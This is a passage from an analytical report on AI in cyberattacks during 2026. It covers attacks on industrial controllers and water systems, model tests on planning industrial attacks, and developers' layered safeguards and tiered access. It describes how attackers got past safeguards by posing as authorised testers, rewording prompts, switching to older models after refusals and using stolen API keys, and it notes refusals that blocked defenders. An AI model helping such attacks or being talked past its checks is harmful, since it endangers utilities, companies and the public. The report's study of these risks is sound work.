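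None of the models in the table is among the strongest of late 2026. Several attackers chose DeepSeek's open-weight models, and others used older versions of Claude. These campaigns are therefore weak evidence of what criminals could do with an unrestricted GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over a better-defended network in every test run.

Criminals also seem to have become more interested in agents since Hughes and colleagues' study. Satter cites the security company Bitsight, which reported that discussions of agents on criminal forums were surging by October 2026.

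### Cases found through attackers' mistakes

Most of these campaigns became public because the attackers were careless. Fagerland found control pages without passwords, and AWS and SOCRadar found servers that anyone could read. OALABS got its logs because the attacker had installed his agents on somebody else's server, and the owner copied everything before removing him. The attacker had also asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco Talos also relied on exposed records.

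In Unit 42's case, the hacker asked the agent to start a file server, and the agent mistakenly shared the whole home folder, including passwords, target lists and its own logs. The hacker had been fairly careful until then, deleting exploits after use and turning off some of the logging.

Careful attackers are probably missing from the sample. Fagerland notes that most of the control pages he found for AI harnesses required a login. He saw no obvious sign of state-sponsored hackers and assumes that they know how to secure a page. There are probably more campaigns than the known ones. The known campaigns may also make AI look more popular with unskilled attackers than it is, because someone who forgets to set a password is more likely to be unskilled.

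A bias in the other direction may exaggerate AI's share of all attacks. An agent records nearly everything it does, while a person working by hand may leave only a few commands behind. Investigators who find an open server will therefore learn more about an attack run by agents and have more to publish.

Exposed servers have one advantage over the cases that companies select for their reports, because the servers also contain evidence of failed attacks. Fagerland could estimate a success rate because he saw the failures, and Unit 42 could report that an agent had breached nobody.

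## Evidence on attacks against critical infrastructure

Some of the poorly protected machines that attackers can find on the internet are industrial controllers, also called programmable logic controllers (PLCs). A controller is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors, follows a program and operates equipment such as motors and valves. At a water tower, for example, it might start a pump when the level drops and stop it when the tank is full. Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs* lists water treatment works, power grids, assembly lines, traffic lights and lifts among the things controllers run. Anyone who can change a controller's program can therefore cause physical damage.

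### Why industrial systems are fragile

Many controllers are so old that their makers no longer issue security updates for them. Owners of newer ones often delay updates because installing one can mean stopping the machinery. Even US government security agencies advise operators to install most fixes during planned downtime. Makers built these systems to run reliably for years, and few have the extra layers of protection that are normal on an office network.

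*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) points out that industrial systems can also react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. Carlini and colleagues argued that attackers can tolerate an unreliable model because they lose little when an attempt fails, but a failed attempt at a water plant could still harm the victim.

How long an outage lasts depends partly on whether staff can run the plant by hand, as engineers did after the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. In a survey cited in an industry coalition's November 2026 report, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security*).

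The specialised knowledge needed to attack industrial control systems has given them some protection. Controllers differ between makers, and every plant uses them differently. An intruder who wants to do more than switch things off at random has to work out what each setting does and how the plant's safety equipment will respond. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports that this effort has often discouraged hackers. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that attackers might once have needed to buy the device or study its manuals. A model that can explain the manuals and write the code would remove much of that work.

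### The Siemens advisory

On 19 August 2026 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the US government's energy and environment agencies published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). They warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States to conduct reconnaissance and develop their ability to attack. The attackers looked for controllers exposed to the internet that had outdated software or weak passwords. They disguised their scripts as ordinary monitoring tools.

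The agencies said the main target sectors were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The targeted device models include safety controllers, which are designed to keep machinery from becoming dangerous.

The agencies think the attackers are probably studying particular facilities and preparing to disrupt them later. They say unauthorised access could, among other things, damage equipment, injure workers and cause further failures elsewhere, but they report no victims, broken machines or interrupted services.

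The agencies are less clear about how far the attackers have gone. They say the attackers are already writing data to controllers as well as reading it, perhaps to test their abilities or prepare for an attack, but elsewhere they describe disruptive changes as something for the future. The attackers may therefore have altered data on real controllers without causing any effect that the agencies know of or were willing to publish.

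The agencies also write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working attack scripts for industrial systems. They give no measurements, don't name the model and don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. Their account is still better evidence than the Five Eyes statement from June, which is a forecast, because it describes something attackers have done.

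Siemens replied that the advisory "does not describe new vulnerabilities" in its controllers. It told Smart Industry that attackers were using new techniques against controllers that customers had set up or operated insecurely, and a spokesman confirmed that these techniques included AI-generated code. The agencies agree that the vulnerabilities were not new, but they blame customers' settings less because they also mention serious known vulnerabilities. On either account, AI helped the attackers exploit existing weaknesses, and owners could remove much of the danger by disconnecting controllers from the internet. Some owners do not know they need to do this because a contractor set up the connection.

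Brian Proctor, an industrial security specialist, was more alarmed. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026), he called the activity in the advisory "the first half of an effects operation" and said the second half would take little effort once the first was done. He may be right about writing the code, but his claim is less convincing about the physical process, because an attacker who can change a value still has to know which change would do harm. Proctor also has a commercial interest in the warning, since he runs Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems.

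### The water attacks of July 2026

About three weeks before the Siemens advisory, attackers interfered with water systems across the United States. Vicens's *Minnesota IT officials disclose 'coordinated cyberattack'* (2026) reports that the state's IT agency disclosed a "coordinated cyberattack" on more than 30 community water systems on 26 and 27 July. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) explains that the attackers reached programmable logic controllers over the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses, so staff could no longer monitor or control the equipment.

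Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reported that the attacks led to boil-water notices and forced some utilities to operate by hand for extended periods.

CISA later said it had seen malicious activity in July against "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector, in a statement quoted by CPO Magazine's *Coordinated Cyber Attack by Suspected Iranian Hackers Affected Over 100 Water Systems*. Some coverage changed the meaning of this figure, such as SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), whose headline refers to utilities instead of systems, although one utility can own several exposed controllers. CISA's figure counts targeted systems, some of which may have kept working.

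The attacks caused disruption, but it was apparently local and limited. According to SecureWorld, CISA said that none of the attacks caused significant disruption. This is hard to reconcile with flooding and boil-water notices unless "significant" means something like a whole town losing its supply. Minnesota's IT agency knew of no city in the state that was asking residents to change how they used drinking water. NBC News found no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI.

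Neither the FBI and EPA notice nor CISA's July alert mentions AI. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) describes many of the controllers as connected directly to a mobile-network modem with no firewall, so the attackers had little need of AI. In SecureWorld's article, only outside experts bring up AI, and they discuss how it helps attackers in general. The July attackers may have used a model to find targets or write scripts, but no official source has said so.

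The FBI had seen the July attacks only on Rockwell Automation controllers, not Siemens ones. Some press reports nevertheless linked these attacks to the Siemens advisory, and Sabin wrote in August that the device named in the advisory had played a key role in the water attacks. The advisory describes its subject as part of a wider pattern of attacks on controllers, but does not say that the same people were responsible.

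*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and five other US government bodies, describes a third campaign, which may overlap with either of the other two. Since at least March 2026, the attackers have targeted government facilities, water systems and energy companies. A few victims suffered disruption and financial loss. At one of them, the attackers loaded a program that kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions meant to keep it within safe limits. The agencies also found that attackers had disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so machinery could become dangerous without staff knowing.

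This is the most dangerous tampering in the three campaigns, and the agencies do not mention AI here either. They describe attackers using the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to poorly configured controllers.

| Campaign | Controllers | Attacker named by officials | Official mention of AI | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens advisory, August 2026 | Siemens | None | AI-generated scripts | None |
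| Iranian-affiliated attacks, since at least March 2026 | Rockwell, Schneider Electric, Siemens | A group affiliated with Iran | None | Disruption and financial loss in a few cases; alarms and shutdowns disabled |
| Water attacks, July 2026 | Rockwell | None | None | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices, manual operation |

Officials have thus linked AI to the one campaign with no reported damage. The number of systems attacked in July is also poor evidence that AI was involved. Hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards compromised at least 75 controllers, some at water utilities, in a campaign that began in November 2023, before the agents described in this report existed.

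### Tests on industrial systems

Frenos published a study in October 2026 of whether models could plan attacks on industrial systems. It tested ten models, which it did not name, and gave them information about possible targets and an objective. The models had to work out the steps that would achieve it. Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to construct a complete attack plan. Sabin's October article gives these success rates:

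| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The three best | Roughly 90% |
| The best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made 252, which is enough to show that the gap between 5% and 90% is not due to chance. The open-weight model's lead over the best of the three frontier models is small enough that it could be.

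The low scores of those three models are puzzling, because Sabin also describes the most successful models as top-tier frontier models. Frenos may have used "frontier" for more than one group of models. Refusals could also have lowered some of the scores, but Sabin doesn't report how often models refused. Since Frenos didn't disclose the models' names, outsiders can't check either explanation or find out whether the public can use the three best models.

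The study tested planning, not execution. A plan can be correct on paper and still fail because the plant's records are out of date, a safety valve opens or an operator notices. Frenos also sells security testing to the owners of industrial systems, so alarming results are good for its business. However, co-founder Harry Thomas said the company had used a fairly simple harness and that a better one could have improved the models' results.

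The consulting company Booz Allen let models act on real equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models achieved every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical machinery. In one case, they reached the industrial control network just over 16 minutes after breaking in at the edge of the network. The models were not familiar with the systems and found other routes when blocked, a kind of improvisation that used to require a specialist. The laboratory result does not show that they could cause an outage at a working plant, where staff might intervene and other safety equipment might limit the damage.

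*Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forescout had Claude adapt an exploit for one industrial controller to work on another model from the same manufacturer. The work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars, and ended with the device permanently disabled. That would be a failure for a spy who wanted lasting access, but perhaps not for a saboteur. The researchers were experts who started with a working exploit, so the experiment shows how AI can save specialists time, not what a beginner could do.

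Attackers may get further if they use more computing power on each attempt. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks, including a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computing power used on an attempt improved the results by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. The newest model tested came out in February 2026, so the study provides little evidence about the absolute ability of current models.

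### Real intrusions involving AI

*AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI model identified, assessed and targeted the utility's control systems by itself. Dragos calls it the first documented AI-assisted attack on an industrial environment, but does not claim in its summary that the model altered any equipment or interrupted the water supply. The case suggests that an intruder who breaks into a utility's office network may no longer need to recognise the industrial systems there, since the model can point them out.

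More such cases are likely if attackers keep using agents against whatever they can reach. Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (1 December 2026) summarises a CISA guide to defending against these attacks. The guide covers several harnesses, including Cairn, which attackers had used against online shops. Incidents had affected federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The Brief places the threat in corporate networks and the buffer zone between them and industrial networks, rather than in industrial controllers. An agent can attack a critical infrastructure organisation, for example by stealing a power company's customer records, without endangering the power supply.

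The closest recent case to an outage was in Britain. The Telegraph reported in August that Iranian-backed hackers had broken into a power plant and caused a four-day shutdown, according to Sabin. The shutdown reportedly did not affect the country's wider electricity supply. CERT-EU, the cyber security service for the European Union's institutions, also lists a disruptive attack on a small British power generator. Sabin's article is about AI but does not report that the hackers used it, and in August the type of plant and the devices they had reached were not publicly known.

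### How much skill an attacker still needs

There is fairly good evidence that AI has made it easier to write attack tools for industrial equipment and to understand unfamiliar systems. US agencies have seen attackers use AI to write scripts, and models can do much of the technical work in the laboratory tests. The size of the effect is unknown because none of these sources compares similar attackers with and without AI. A trial like RAND's, using industrial equipment and people with no experience of it, would be much more informative than another set of expert opinions.

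The lower barrier also matters less for the simplest attacks, since changing the password on an unprotected controller never took much skill. AI could make more difference to attacks that require an understanding of the plant, such as the one in which hackers kept a plant running while overriding its safety limits. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats this kind of knowledge as the real barrier to sabotage. Those hackers had links to a state, which can hire or train specialists. If a model can supply the same knowledge, criminals and political activists could attempt similar attacks, but there is no confirmed case of an unskilled attacker doing so.

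None of the official documents attributes an outage to AI. Showing that AI caused one would require evidence that a model's work let attackers change a real controller or another essential system, and that the change stopped a service. The Siemens advisory describes AI-generated scripts but no stopped service. The July attacks did disrupt services, but with no sign of AI, so combining the two cases would greatly overstate the evidence.

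The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance, though. A utility's investigators may find a changed password or program on a controller without seeing the conversation in which a model helped prepare the attack. An attacker could also cause an outage without touching a controller. Colonial Pipeline, for example, shut down its own pipeline after a ransomware attack. An agent that can take over an ordinary office network might therefore be able to cause an outage.

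The scale of such an outage would depend on how many systems the attacker could disrupt at once. A commentator for SANS, a security training organisation, points out that water systems are not connected in a grid, so attackers have to attack each one separately. This limits the damage from any single break-in, but agents reduce the labour that such repetitive work requires. The FBI and EPA found that several victims had similar networks set up by outside contractors, which could let attackers repeat a successful attack at other utilities.

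## How access is restricted and how well it works

AI developers can try to prevent attacks by keeping a model from the public, checking users' identities before giving them access to certain functions, training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening requests and answers automatically, and closing the accounts of people who misuse it. Anthropic and OpenAI have used all of these measures. They often combine several on the same model because each fails in a different way.

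### The layers of restriction

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it for declining them. Every copy of the model keeps this behaviour unless someone trains it out. But the model has little besides the conversation to show whether a request is legitimate, and attackers have repeatedly got help from Claude and other models by posing as authorised testers.

A misuse classifier is an automated check outside the model that can block a harmful request or answer. The developer can adjust it without retraining the model. OpenAI tells its security customers that the model may decline to help, or that the system around it may block the request, slow it down or pass it to a different model.

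Account bans draw on more evidence, because an investigator can look at everything a user has asked for over several weeks. They also make the other layers work better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier stops 95% of harmful requests and an attacker keeps rewording the same one. If every try had the same independent chance, the probability of getting at least one answer in 20 tries would be

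1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the provider closes the account after five blocked requests, the probability falls to

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their chances would probably be better than in this example, but breaking into a network usually takes many answers. Bans also depend on new accounts being hard to get, because each new account would give an attacker five more tries.

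### Identity checks and tiers of access

Identity checks let a provider relax its other safeguards for some customers. OpenAI launched its trusted-access scheme in February 2026 with automated identity verification and later added more levels, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak. Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October. The table shows the current version of both schemes.

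| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected vulnerabilities | Identity or business check |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Evidence of real testing work, background checks on staff |
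| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Identity check; individuals also need a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the Astra models too, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber | Review of the organisation and its work |

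Anthropic includes its Mythos models in every tier, so an independent researcher who passes the checks can use one for defensive work with looser safeguards. OpenAI, however, keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for everyone below the Daybreak Red tier, which individuals cannot apply for.

OpenAI also has a model above these tiers, GPT-6 Cyber, which it launched on 5 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as a version of Astra built to keep vulnerability research in scope. That would address the danger of an agent accessing machines it has no permission to test. Organisations in Daybreak Red need separate approval to use the model and can connect only from approved internet addresses.

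A developer can loosen safeguards without removing every layer. When OpenAI introduced the Blue tier in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described it as access to GPT-5.6 Sol "without its system-level cyber guardrails", while OpenAI described safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive security work". Under either description, the model itself could still refuse requests.

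The checks themselves have weaknesses. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have certain security controls, such as company-managed devices, so this check depends on the signer being reliable. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised for the disruption but did not say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone had wrongly gained access.

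Anthropic can also give customers a model's results without letting them prompt it. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt a model directly. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and list flaws with suggested fixes, but they cannot ask it for an exploit. This gives users much less opportunity to persuade the model to help with an attack, although a list of flaws would still help a thief who had obtained another company's code.

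### When a model counts as too dangerous

OpenAI decides how much protection a model needs partly by rating its abilities under the Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model with the highest rating, "Critical", can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. A model also qualifies as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

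GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of ability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company delayed the model's release until 3 September.

The rating therefore held the model back for less than four weeks, but it also changed the conditions of release. OpenAI added stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved copies and monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anyone who stole an unencrypted copy could run it without the company's classifiers. OpenAI also gave the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers first and said Daybreak Blue users would follow, but most Blue users can still use Astra only with the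 standard safeguards.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a comparable threshold in its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the September 2025 version, a model reaches this threshold if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google also sets an earlier alert level so that it can prepare before a model reaches the threshold.

OpenAI's threshold is easier to test than Google's because it describes what a model can do, which a company can check on a cyber range or on real software. Google's threshold describes uplift, or how much a model helps attackers, which depends on who they are and what they could already do. Researchers have hardly measured uplift for the models of late 2026. But Google's threshold tracks the harm more closely, because a very capable model adds little danger if attackers cannot use it. Under both frameworks,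 the company that wants to sell the model also judges whether it has reached the threshold.

### What the law requires

The law mostly regulates how developers manage these risks and lets them decide which customers get which functions. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists cyberattacks among those risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

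The US Congress has not passed an equivalent law. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including some cyberattacks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law. None of these laws requires a company to check a security tester's passport or run a particular classifier.

The US government can intervene through export controls. According to a notice linked from Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the government issued a directive to suspend all access to the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The suspension does not seem to have lasted, because Anthropic now offers later Mythos models to vetted customers. Suspending all access is less selective than using a classifier, because it stops defenders as well as attackers.

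### Project Glasswing and the head start

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the main case of a developer withholding a model from the public because of what it could do in an attack. Claude Mythos Preview could already exploit unknown vulnerabilities when Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and the company gave access only to roughly 50 organisations. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners.

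Anthropic wanted these organisations to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached criminals. In an April statement quoted by ITPro, the company said that defending the world's systems "might take years", while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

Anthropic widened access quickly. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including companies in power, water and health care. It wrote then that releasing such abilities to everyone would need safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built. By 21 August it had made Claude Fable 5 broadly available, with blocks on dual-use cyber work. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that the company merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program in October.

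Whether the head start worked depends on how many flaws the defenders fixed in time. The only detailed public figures concern open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws that Mythos Preview and earlier Claude models have found in such software.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
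| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

In November the tracking company VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), based on the ledger in which Anthropic records the status of individual findings. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers and were not marked as fixed. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they had received.

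Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the two counts measure different things. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report. Only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The larger number is the better measure of repairs and puts the share fixed at about 12%. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and ended its article with an advertisement for its products.

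Anthropic's own totals suggest that maintainers have fixed about 100 flaws a month, with the number fixed rising from 97 in late May to 629 in early November. Repairs look as if they had almost stopped in the figures from VulnCheck, which wrote that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September and only 15 fixes. Even at 100 fixes a month, maintainers would need nearly four more years to fix the rest of the flaws already reported, assuming all of them are real and need fixing.

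### Why the fixes came slowly

There are too few people to check what the models find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate the findings. The outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic had passed on to maintainers after review. Some of these may be duplicates, but Anthropic says it has held back many real ones because it lacks the capacity to report them.

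Anthropic has since shifted part of the checking to the maintainers. Under the service it launched in October, a project can ask for a free scan and sort through the results itself. For example, Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could see, curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, about three-quarters of those it had judged. It had confirmed six as minor and had yet to decide on the other nine.

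That can be consistent with Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for findings that turned out to be real, because the figure covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and counts duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer does not intend to fix. Even if accurate, it can be a poor measure of how useful the average report is to its recipient. Severity ratings also cause friction. In an analysis that VulnCheck cited, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories.

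The public count also omits much of the work Glasswing was meant to support, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without recording them in Anthropic's ledger. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic considered serious. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many fixes as usual and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These are the companies' own statements, and outsiders can't check them without the underlying counts, but they suggest that well-staffed companies benefited more than volunteer projects did.

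VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and treated this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The finding is at least as consistent with the precautions having worked, because attackers have less chance to use a flaw that the software's maker hears about first and repairs.

The 1,654 duplicates in the ledger are more worrying. VulnCheck had warned that the longer findings remain unresolved, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaws. If most of the duplicates are flaws that other people also found, an attacker with a capable model could find them too. In that case, keeping a flaw secret while its maintainer works through a backlog gives less protection than it used to.

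The head start was too short for open-source maintainers to fix most of the reported flaws. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests within weeks, though with OpenAI's safeguards in place. When GPT-6 Astra became generally available, less than five months after Glasswing began, maintainers had fixed only a small part of the flaws. The delay still had some value, because those fixes protect anyone who installs them, and releasing Mythos Preview in April would have given it to attackers before maintainers had started on them.

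### Whether the restrictions reduce misuse

The most favourable evidence is Anthropic's finding, in its September 2026 report, that none of the cyberattacks it had detected up to August used Fable or Mythos. Anthropic says these models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work.

The safeguards may well have contributed to this result, but it would look much the same if they had not. Until August, Mythos went mainly to some 200 organisations that Anthropic had chosen for their role in securing important software, and such a group should contain few criminals with or without classifiers. Fable was available to many more people but had not been on the market for long. Anthropic can also count only the misuse it detects, so a skilled attacker who disguises each request would not be counted.

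The report mentions one exception to this clean record, a case of illicit distillation rather than a cyberattack. Someone used the answers of a Fable or Mythos-class model to train another model. Anthropic does not say whether the new model gained any of the original's hacking ability, but the case shows that determined users did reach these models for purposes the company forbids.

A better test would compare misuse per user on models with strict and loose safeguards over the same months. Anthropic has the data but has not published such a comparison. The comparison would also have to account for criminals choosing the model they expect to give them the least trouble.

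Attackers' own records provide more direct evidence. The thief who attacked online retailers in the summer of 2026 ran his coordinating agent on Claude Opus 4.6 after newer models refused. The newer safeguards kept him from using the models he apparently wanted, but he still breached at least 27 companies with an older Claude model and Chinese open-weight models. Restricting the newest model does less good while the same company sells an older one that is easier to misuse.

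Pushing an attacker towards a weaker model still has some value. Opus 4.6 is much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, and that difference could determine whether a well-defended company withstands an attack. It probably matters much less for a small shop with an unpatched website. The restrictions are therefore likely to protect difficult targets better than easy ones. If the labour argument is right, however, small victims have the greater need for protection, because attacks on them will increase the most.

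### Stolen accounts

Customer checks don't protect against misuse by someone other than the person who passed them. A thief who steals an account, or the key that lets a program use it, can use the paid service in the customer's name. To the provider, the thief looks like an established company with a normal payment history. When the provider notices the misuse and closes the account, the victim loses access, and the attacker can move on to another stolen account.

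The attacker Anthropic calls GTG-50020 got access through stolen customer accounts. The political hacker GTG-50029 also relied on other customers' keys. Some of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks at the victim's expense. They used it to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity company and continue an attack on a non-profit organisation. One of them also worked on his online shop for stolen payment cards.

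Providers have responded with stricter rules for vetted customers, whose accounts are the most valuable to steal. Anthropic requires customers in its lowest tier to replace their keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys starting 15 December 2026. Customers in the higher tiers must already disable long-lived keys. A thief could not use a key that expires within a week for three weeks of attacks without repeatedly stealing its replacements.

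OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key, a small device that someone must have in hand to log in. Members also go through a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The key makes a stolen password nearly useless by itself, but it helps less if an intruder already controls a computer where the member is logged in.

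These rules do not cover ordinary customers, who are far more numerous. Their accounts have the standard safeguards, which attackers have often bypassed through prompting. Requiring a hardware key from every small business that uses a chatbot would be hard to justify, so stolen accounts are likely to remain an easy way around bans.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up every safeguard except the model's trained refusals, which users can remove. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can take down the download page but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

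Restrictions on closed models can help only until open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap held for every model, one as capable as April's Mythos Preview would have been available to download by about October or November, and the equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would follow in March or April 2027.

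Such dates are rough, because the lag measured on tests can differ from the lag in real attacks. An open-weight model may do well on familiar puzzles but fail in an unfamiliar network. Running a very large model also takes expensive hardware, though criminals can rent it or steal access to it. But even a lag twice as long would be short compared with the years some owners take to install updates.

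Anthropic made a similar forecast in June. It expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. Attacks could then become much more frequent and less predictable. The case for limiting open weights rests on this warning and on the permanence of a release. If a model could do serious damage in the hands of any user, someone has to discover this and act before the weights are published. Supporters of limits usually want them only for models above some level of ability, which would leave most open-weight models unrestricted.

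Critics reply that Anthropic would profit from such limits because free models compete with the ones it sells. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this accusation in November 2025, after the report on GTG-1002. He said that people seeking regulatory capture were scaring the public with dubious studies so that open models would be regulated out of existence. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. AISI's tests now support the part about what the strongest models can do.

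In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the danger of open weights should be judged by how much they add to what attackers can already do with closed models and ordinary tools. They found too little research at the time to measure this difference. Later that year, a US government review recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them.

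The comparison is still the right one, but the answer may have changed since 2024, when no agent could take over a company's network. The danger added by open-weight models also depends on how well closed models are guarded. Open-weight models add fairly little as long as an attacker can get the same help from a commercial model by claiming to be a tester. As companies improve their safeguards, open-weight models matter more to anyone those companies turn away, as they already did to the attacker who targeted the retailers.

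The most practical objection to limits is that they would not reach the Chinese developers who make the leading open-weight models. An American or European law could keep domestic companies from publishing their files, but Chinese models would stay online. Attackers would keep the models they have, and defenders who need to run one privately would have fewer to choose from. Limits would work much better if China adopted them too. It has its own reasons to consider this, since GTG-10007's victims included Chinese companies and anyone can use a downloaded model to attack the country that made it.

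A developer could also delay publishing a model's files and let defenders use the model first, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A company could do this without a new law or a permanent ban on release. The delay's value would depend on how many flaws defenders could fix in that time. Open-source maintainers have so far fixed about 100 flaws a month from Anthropic's reports.

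## What refusals cost defenders

Safeguards that stop attackers can also stop the people responding to an attack. Security staff handle malware, stolen passwords and exploits every day, and their questions about this material can look much like an attacker's. In July 2026, safeguards blocked staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, while they were investigating a break-in.

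### The Hugging Face intrusion

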